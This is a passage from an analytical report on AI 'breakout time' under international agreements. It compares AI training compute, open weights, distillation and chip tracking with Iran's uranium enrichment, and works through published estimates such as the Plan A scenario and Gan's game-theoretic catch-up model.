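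A state could also do much of this research before breaking an agreement, since experiments below the training limit might be legal. Iran could similarly have prepared the non-nuclear parts of a bomb before enriching to weapon grade. The 167 days would then be about right for a well-prepared state, but an unprepared one might need years. Including experiments in the total also changes the comparison between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute overall, because OpenAI's R&D compute spending was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

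### Existing models as enriched uranium

A state rarely has to start from nothing. In the Iranian case, uranium enriched to 3.5 percent already contained 72 percent of the enrichment work needed for a bomb, and 20 percent uranium contained about 95 percent. A trained model also contains stored work, since its owner can continue training it or use its outputs to train another.

The simplest way is to take an existing pre-trained model and do only the post-training. In Epoch AI's illustration of the newer method, pre-training accounts for $20 million of a $22 million total. A state with suitable weights would therefore have 91 percent of the work already done, and the 167-day run would shrink to about 15 days. For comparison, that share lies between the shares of enrichment work already done in 3.5 percent and 20 percent uranium. The share falls as developers spend more on post-training, so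 the illustration may already overstate the saving.

Published weights make such a start available to every state. Epoch AI estimates that any frontier capability is likely to be widely available in open models in less than a year. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, describe a July 2026 test in which British and American government institutes had Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, try to break into a simulated company network. The task had 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability. An open model therefore gives a state a long head start but does not bring it to the frontier.

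A state can also use a stronger model that it doesn't possess. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. Epoch AI's newsletter gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's capability for about 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. Three percent of 167 days is five days. But DistilBERT and its teacher were tiny by current standards, and distillation alone doesn't take a model beyond its teacher, so the saving applies to matching an existing level of capability. Distillation needs only ordinary access to the teacher. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic disclosed that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's model, for this purpose.

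Stored work is easier to calculate for uranium than for AI models. The separative work formula gives the exact saving from any stock, and two half-sized stocks save the same as one full one. An analyst can't subtract the operations used to train an old model from those a new one needs. Developers normally pre-train a larger model from scratch, so much of the old computing may not reduce the work required, while distillation can save far more operations than it uses.

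A state can also give up a stock of uranium, as Iran did under the JCPOA, and inspectors can weigh what is left. Barnett notes that the weights of the leading open models fit on a cheap disk, at only about a terabyte. Even if a state deleted every copy of a model, he writes, it might be unable to prove this to other states. Published weights cannot be recalled. An agreement can therefore do little to lengthen breakout time by reducing the starting stock, and has to rely mainly on controlling chips.

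### Half a stock and a faster rate

Earlier work saves time in uranium enrichment as well as in AI. A state that already has half the weapon-grade uranium it needs for a bomb has half the work left, about 2,680 SWU instead of 5,360, and finishes in half the time. If it has only enough 3.5 percent uranium for half a bomb, it needs 750 SWU for that half and 2,680 for the rest, which together is 36 percent less than if it started from nothing.

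A stock of enriched uranium reduces the work left but doesn't change how fast the centrifuges work. A capable AI model also reduces the work left, and it may help its owner find better training methods, which would reduce the work further. Barnett writes that a model that took 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, so a state could set many copies to work on this research without a large cluster.

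How much current models speed up research is in dispute, and most of the evidence comes from Anthropic. Its safety policy sets a threshold that is met when one year brings as much progress as two years would have at the earlier rate, automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of that doubling, and the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined internal data and interviewed staff over 11 weeks. It found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had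 not caused this, and attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI. It saw no sign of bottlenecks that would soon stop the trend, though human researchers still directed the work.

The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the material that METR had found most informative, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The result also depends on models that outsiders cannot test. thezvi's newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* accepts METR's conclusion but notes that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump and otherwise no change in the rate. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

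Staff using Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey in May for its small sample and its framing, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Progress had less than doubled, so even if the figure were right, most of the extra productivity was not turning into faster progress.

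Anthropic's position changed during the autumn. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two in August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold, although Zinner reports that most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned against that view. According to thezvi, the September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and Anthropic did not claim a doubling.

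On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The day before, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this uncertain. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

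Even a real doubling at Anthropic might not carry over to a state with a limited stock of chips. The feedback speeds up if doubling the total research effort more than doubles efficiency, and slows down otherwise. Epoch AI's newsletter reports that published estimates fall on both sides of that threshold, and that they leave out the part of past progress that came from ever larger training runs. The newsletter leans against a runaway acceleration because new ideas need large amounts of computing to test and exploit. A state with a fixed stock of chips would reach that limit sooner than Anthropic, whose computing is still growing.

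If the state did double its pace, it would make two years' progress in one. Compute requirements that had been falling 3-fold a year would fall 9-fold, and after a year the 167-day run would take 19 days instead of 56.

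## Published estimates of AI breakout under an agreement

The AI calculations so far assume a state that trains openly on chips it already holds. Under an agreement, inspectors would watch most of those chips. A violator would have to use chips the inspectors had missed, or resume work in secret and hope to finish before anyone could respond. Estimates for these cases published in 2026 range from a few months to more than ten years, and much of the difference comes from how they define the end of a breakout.

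### The chips Plan A would miss

*AI 2040* (2026) is a year-by-year scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. The group calls the scenario Plan A and offers it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing towards superintelligence. They develop AI under mutual inspection, pause in 2035 at about the level of the best human experts, and continue in 2040.

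The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains the inspections in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Auditors in the few factories that make AI chips would follow every new chip to a licensed customer. Investigators would trace existing chips through sales records, which would be easier because most are in enormous data centres. Both countries would then move their chips to licensed sites that the other side can inspect. The group estimates that this would account for 98.5 percent of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of a podcast about the plan, say that about 99 percent of AI computing is in large data centres that states could declare.

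Physical inspection needs no new technology. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors could start at once by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras, mainly to check that declared chips stay where they are. But watching declared chips gives no direct information about undeclared ones. Investigators would have to reconstruct how many chips were sold before the agreement, and the IAEA does not expect to be able to reconstruct how many centrifuges Iran made after February 2021.

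In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, and about half are used for AI research. In one branch, a covert Chinese project has around 500,000, or 0.25% of the total. The total is a forecast. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from the group's previous scenario, projected 100 million H100e by December 2027 and growth of 2.25-fold a year, which would give about 240 million by the start of 2029. If the stock instead kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the rate Emberson estimated for recent years, it would pass 700 million.

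Alexander applies the missing 1.5 percent to China's chips, but the plan's supplement on covert projects estimates that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the whole world's AI computing (an 80 percent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. That is between 200,000 and 2.8 million of 200 million H100e, with a central estimate of about 1.5 million. If China held a tenth of the world's chips, 1.5 percent of its own stock would be only 300,000. Members of the group had different intuitions about this part of the plan and say they remain substantially uncertain.

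Whichever base is right, the number of missing chips is a small difference between two large numbers, the chips produced and the chips tracked. Tracking 97 percent of chips instead of 98.5 percent doubles the number missing. A one percent error in a count of 200 million H100e is 2 million H100e, four times the size of the project in the scenario. Factory records should establish total production more accurately than company accounts do, so the real error may be smaller than the error in today's public estimates.

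The next table applies the training-time formula to the missing chips, assuming that all of them are used for one run at 35 percent of their 16-bit speed. The smaller run is the Grok 4 example. The larger run takes 4 × 10^28 operations. A reader quoted in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* gives that figure for the fictional company in the group's previous scenario when it developed one of its most advanced systems.

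| Share tracked | Chips missed | Run of 5 × 10^26 | Run of 4 × 10^28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.75% | 500,000 H100e | 33 days | 7.3 years |
| 99% | 2 million | 8 days | 1.8 years |
| 98.5% | 3 million | 6 days | 1.2 years |
| 97% | 6 million | 3 days | 7 months |

Smuggling figures give some idea of how many chips investigators might have to find. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e reached China by the end of 2025 in violation of American export controls, with a median of 660,000. That median is about 3 percent of the world's stock at the time, or twice the share that Plan A expects to miss. The same number of chips would be a third of one percent of the 200 million H100e in 2029, which is still more than the scenario's covert project has. But China could declare these chips under an agreement, and many of them probably do ordinary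 commercial work, so the figure measures how incomplete sales records are, not how many chips a secret project would have.

### More than a decade

Alexander reports the group's estimate that a country hiding 1.5 percent of its computing would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage over its rival. He gives this as one reason to finish the agreement's work within ten or twenty years. His other reasons are that agreements between rivals tend to collapse, and that better chips and algorithms may eventually make it possible to train a dangerous model on a university-sized computer, when tracking large data centres would no longer help.

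The group mainly argues that computing drives progress and that the covert project would have very little of it. Its 500,000 H100e would equal 0.5% of the chips used for AI research elsewhere. The group also expects other countries would very likely detect a project of that size, though it is less sure of this than of the project's slower progress.

The estimate also depends on how fast algorithms improve. If the operations needed for a given model kept falling 3-fold a year and the covert project could use every improvement, it could wait almost two years, start the larger run in the table, and finish in 2.8 years, including the wait, instead of 7.3. Plan A therefore restricts algorithmic progress and lets AI advance mainly through more computing, since algorithms can leak to a secret project while chips have to be physically delivered.

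One objection in online discussion of the plan is that a secret project might find a design that needs much less computing. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* replies that such jumps seem to have been rare at computing levels far below the frontier, and that nothing in the plan would make them more likely. Another reader, in a discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, points out that holding back algorithms while computing grows would make any eventual breakthrough more powerful. The two claims are compatible, since such a breakthrough may be unlikely in any given year and still be the main way the decade estimate could prove far too long.

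### Catch-up time and the critical window

Plan A's covert project has only the chips that investigators missed, but Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers a whole national programme that secretly resumes work during a pause. One country leads another by six months, and both have agreed to stop improving their AI. Catch-up time is the number of months the follower would need to reach the level at which the leader stopped.

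The follower can advance through its own research and through diffusion, meaning what it learns from the leader's work. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it is fast at first and fades as the gap narrows. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, catch-up time is

**ln(1 + u) ÷ δ**

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops. If diffusion supplies 80 percent of the follower's initial progress, u is 4 and catching a stopped leader takes twice as long as the follower's lag. A six-month lead then gives the leader about 12 months.

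Chips keep accumulating during the pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the pace of research, so a follower that broke out a year into the pause would do its own research twice as fast as one that broke out at the start. The time the follower needs to catch up with the leader falls from 12 months for a breakout at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two, although neither country's AI has improved during the pause. The response window is this catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. In Gan's example, the follower breaks out after one year and inspectors detect it ten months later. Detection after ten months would have been early enough for a breakout at the start of the pause, but in this case the follower has already passed the leader.

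Gan then calculates the shortest window at which both countries would still join the agreement and keep to it. He gives each country a value of 2.5 from cooperating, 3.2 from a successful breakout and 1.0 from an open race. If inspectors catch a violator in time, the other side restarts and both end up in the race. Breaking out is therefore no better than cooperating if the chance of being caught in time is at least (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 percent.

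Findings arrive at random at an average rate of m a month, so the chance of at least one in a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). A 32 percent chance requires m × w to equal 0.383. Monitoring at rate m costs each country 27 × m, and neither will accept a cost above the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing, so m can be at most 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.0556. The critical window, the shortest that allows a 32 percent chance at that rate, is 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.89 months. Catch-up time falls to that length at month 18.9, after which preventing a breakout requires more monitoring than either country will accept.

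| Months into the pause | Catch-up time | Average time to a finding, if monitoring is just enough to deter | Will both countries pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 27 months | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | No |

The most intensive monitoring they will pay for produces a finding every 18 months on average.

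This is a weak standard of deterrence. It makes a breakout unattractive on average, but a breakout that went ahead would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Even at the start of the pause, the most monitoring the countries would pay for has only a 49 percent chance of detecting a violation within the 12-month window, so a government that insisted on at least an even chance of detection could never sign the agreement given these estimates.

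### How much depends on the inputs

Gan calls the numbers illustrative. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project, the payoffs are not based on evidence, and he takes compute growth as given. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. All the figures are his except the one for nine-month doubling, which comes from refitting his equations to the same targets.

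| Change | Last month in which cooperation works |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every nine months | About 27 |
| Follower's own research is 27 percent as fast as the leader's, instead of 13 | 8.0 |
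| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |
| Leader would gain 55 percent of control in a race, instead of 50 | 10.8 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

Gan assumes faster growth than recent data support. Epoch AI finds that new capacity doubles every nine months, and using that rate instead would extend the agreement by about eight months.

The agreement works for less time if the follower is stronger. In the base case, the follower's own research is equivalent to using 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned about 7 percent as much AI compute as the five largest American owners. In Gan's model, a follower with that share would do research about 27 percent as fast as the leader. Catch-up time would then start at 9.1 months, and the agreement would stop working after eight months instead of nineteen. A follower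 with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. That is shorter than the critical window from the first day, so the agreement could not start, although it could if monitoring cost half as much.

The cost of monitoring may be Gan's least plausible input. On the first day of his base case, monitoring uses up more than half of each country's gain from cooperating. The podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox puts the first verification hardware at single-digit billions of dollars and the extra cost of each new data centre at 0.1 to 1 percent. Those sums cannot be converted directly into Gan's units, but they suggest that monitoring could be cheaper than he assumes. Neither estimate includes the political difficulty of letting a rival's inspectors into sensitive sites.

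Gan acknowledges a more basic difficulty with his model. Suppose the follower breaks out on the first day and the leader, unaware, waits the full 36 months. The follower passes the leader's frozen level after a year, but then has nobody to learn from, and its own research is slow. When the leader restarts, compute has grown 64-fold and research runs eight times as fast as at the start, so the leader reaches the final milestone, AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6, before the follower does. Gan writes that this breakout would not be decisive if decisiveness meant arriving first. The critical window therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a state could use it to attack or coerce its rival.

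The payoffs also assume milder risks than the scenario from which Gan takes his other numbers, in which an all-out race has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. At those odds the leader would rather keep waiting than race, so its threat to restart is not credible until six months of safety research have made racing less dangerous. Cooperation would then work only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

### If chip production stopped

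In Gan's model, catch-up time shrinks during the pause because compute keeps growing, so an agreement that also capped chip production would stop the decline. If the follower's compute stops growing on the first day, his equations give a catch-up time of about 15 months for as long as both countries comply. If growth stops after a year, catch-up time stays at about 10.4 months. If it stops after two years, the figure is 6.6 months, which is below the critical window. A cap would have to take effect before about month 23 to keep catch-up time above that window.

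Plan A, by contrast, lets compute grow enormously during the agreement. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, from the research organisation Forethought, compares the accumulated chips to fuel waiting for a spark. It adds that companies under the plan could keep discovering new algorithms, which they would have to publish, while a joint body decided which were too dangerous to use. A defector could adopt all the banned algorithms almost at once. More companies and countries would also have enough computing power to attempt a breakout.

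*Plan A's problem with dry tinder* estimates that if the deal collapsed in 2033, an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors, would run 25 times as fast as it would have without the deal. If the deal collapsed in 2040, the explosion would run about 600 times as fast, so a process that would have taken a year might take less than a day. A reader replied that computing power is not the only input, because some experiments take a week no matter how many chips are available. If those multiples refer to compute, Gan's assumption about research would reduce them to about 5 and 24. The year-long process would then take ten weeks after a 2033 collapse or 15 days after a 2040 collapse, and even 15 days would leave very little time to respond.

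A cap on chips would also make a covert project relatively stronger. If the world's stock had stayed at its end-2025 level of about 20 million H100e, the 500,000 in Plan A's covert project would make up 2.5 percent of it, ten times their share in the scenario. But the cap would slow a government that decides to break the agreement with all its chips. Which effect matters more depends on whether inspectors are more likely to miss hidden chips or to react too slowly to the misuse of declared ones.

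Some readers of Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, prefer the second approach. One proposes mainly restricting chip supply and letting algorithms improve, though the shortage of chips would slow that improvement. He thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. One respondent calls it one of about five plans that can compete with the published version.

### A target of two to three years

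A proposal that appeared online in September 2026, shortly before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, derives its limits from the desired warning time. Its author takes the JCPOA's one-year breakout time as a model and would cap the capabilities of permitted AI at a level from which a skilled and well-funded team would need at least two to three years to reach gravely dangerous abilities. He defines these as full automation of AI research or the ability to carry out attacks with biological weapons.

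He chooses two to three years because he doesn't trust the estimate. Progress speeds up as models help build their successors, so the last stretch before the danger level takes less time than an equal stretch earlier. He wants to be confident of actually getting at least one year, since governments and international bodies react slowly. He would rather aim for three years and get one than aim for one and get four months. That allows for a threefold error, whereas official and outside estimates for the JCPOA differed by a factor of about two.

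The limits would also change. If someone published a method that made training 20 percent more efficient, the authority running the pause could order states to delete their best permitted model and return to the previous one. If someone publicly released a powerful model, the authority could reduce the number of chips anyone may hold. Fixed caps on training runs don't adjust for better methods.

By the author's own estimates, the target is hard to reach. He thinks fully automated AI research is one to two years away at the current pace, and that public models are six to eight months behind the best private ones. If he is right, deleting every private frontier model would leave about 1.5 to 2.7 years before fully automated AI research. Three years would be impossible without restricting chips, and two would be possible only if his longer forecast is right. He suggests deleting at least GPT-6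 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1 models. Barnett's doubt that states could prove such deletions applies fully to this proposal.

Moving limits are also harder to negotiate and enforce than fixed ones. Inspectors could check the JCPOA's limits on centrifuges and uranium without agreeing on how long a breakout would take. Under the September proposal, the authority would have to re-estimate breakout time whenever methods improved, and a single leaked paper could force every member to give up its best AI. Countries that depended on that AI would have a strong reason to dispute the estimate.

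The author doesn't convert his target into a number of chips, though he notes that a lower chip limit would make up for a more capable starting model. The training-time formula gives a rough conversion for a run of 4 × 10^28 operations, the fictional figure used above. For that run to take at least three years, a state could have no more than about 1.2 million usable H100s. If better methods cut the requirement 3-fold a year and the state could wait for them, the limit would fall to about 400,000. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025.

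### Three end points

These authors use the idea of breakout for different events.

| Source | Who breaks out | When the breakout succeeds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | A secret project with the chips inspectors missed | It gains a decisive advantage | More than ten years |
| Gan | The follower's national programme | It reaches the leader's frozen level | 12 months, falling to 5.7 after two years |
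| September 2026 proposal | A skilled team starting from permitted models | It can automate AI research or attack with biological weapons | At least two to three years, as a target |

Gan's equations provide a rough check on the first of these. In his model, the leading programme at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Without any growth in compute, it would take about 32 months. If the leading programme starts with the 100 million H100e that Plan A's scenario assigns to AI research, a project with a fixed 3 million would take about 5.8 times as long, or 15 years, which fits the estimate of more than a decade. A project with 6 million H100e would take 11 years, and one with 500,000 would take 37. These three times would be halved if the leading programme had only a quarter of the world's research chips.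 None of these figures accounts for leaked algorithms.

Doubling the missing chips therefore shortens this kind of breakout by only 29 percent, while it halves the time for a single training run. Errors in counting chips would affect Plan A's long estimate less than they would affect a limit on training runs. But the project that needs 37 years to overtake the world could finish a run the size of Grok 4's in 33 days, and a run of 10^24 operations, the limit Scher and colleagues propose, in less than two hours. If an agreement is meant to prevent such runs, inspectors have to find the missing chips before a run begins.
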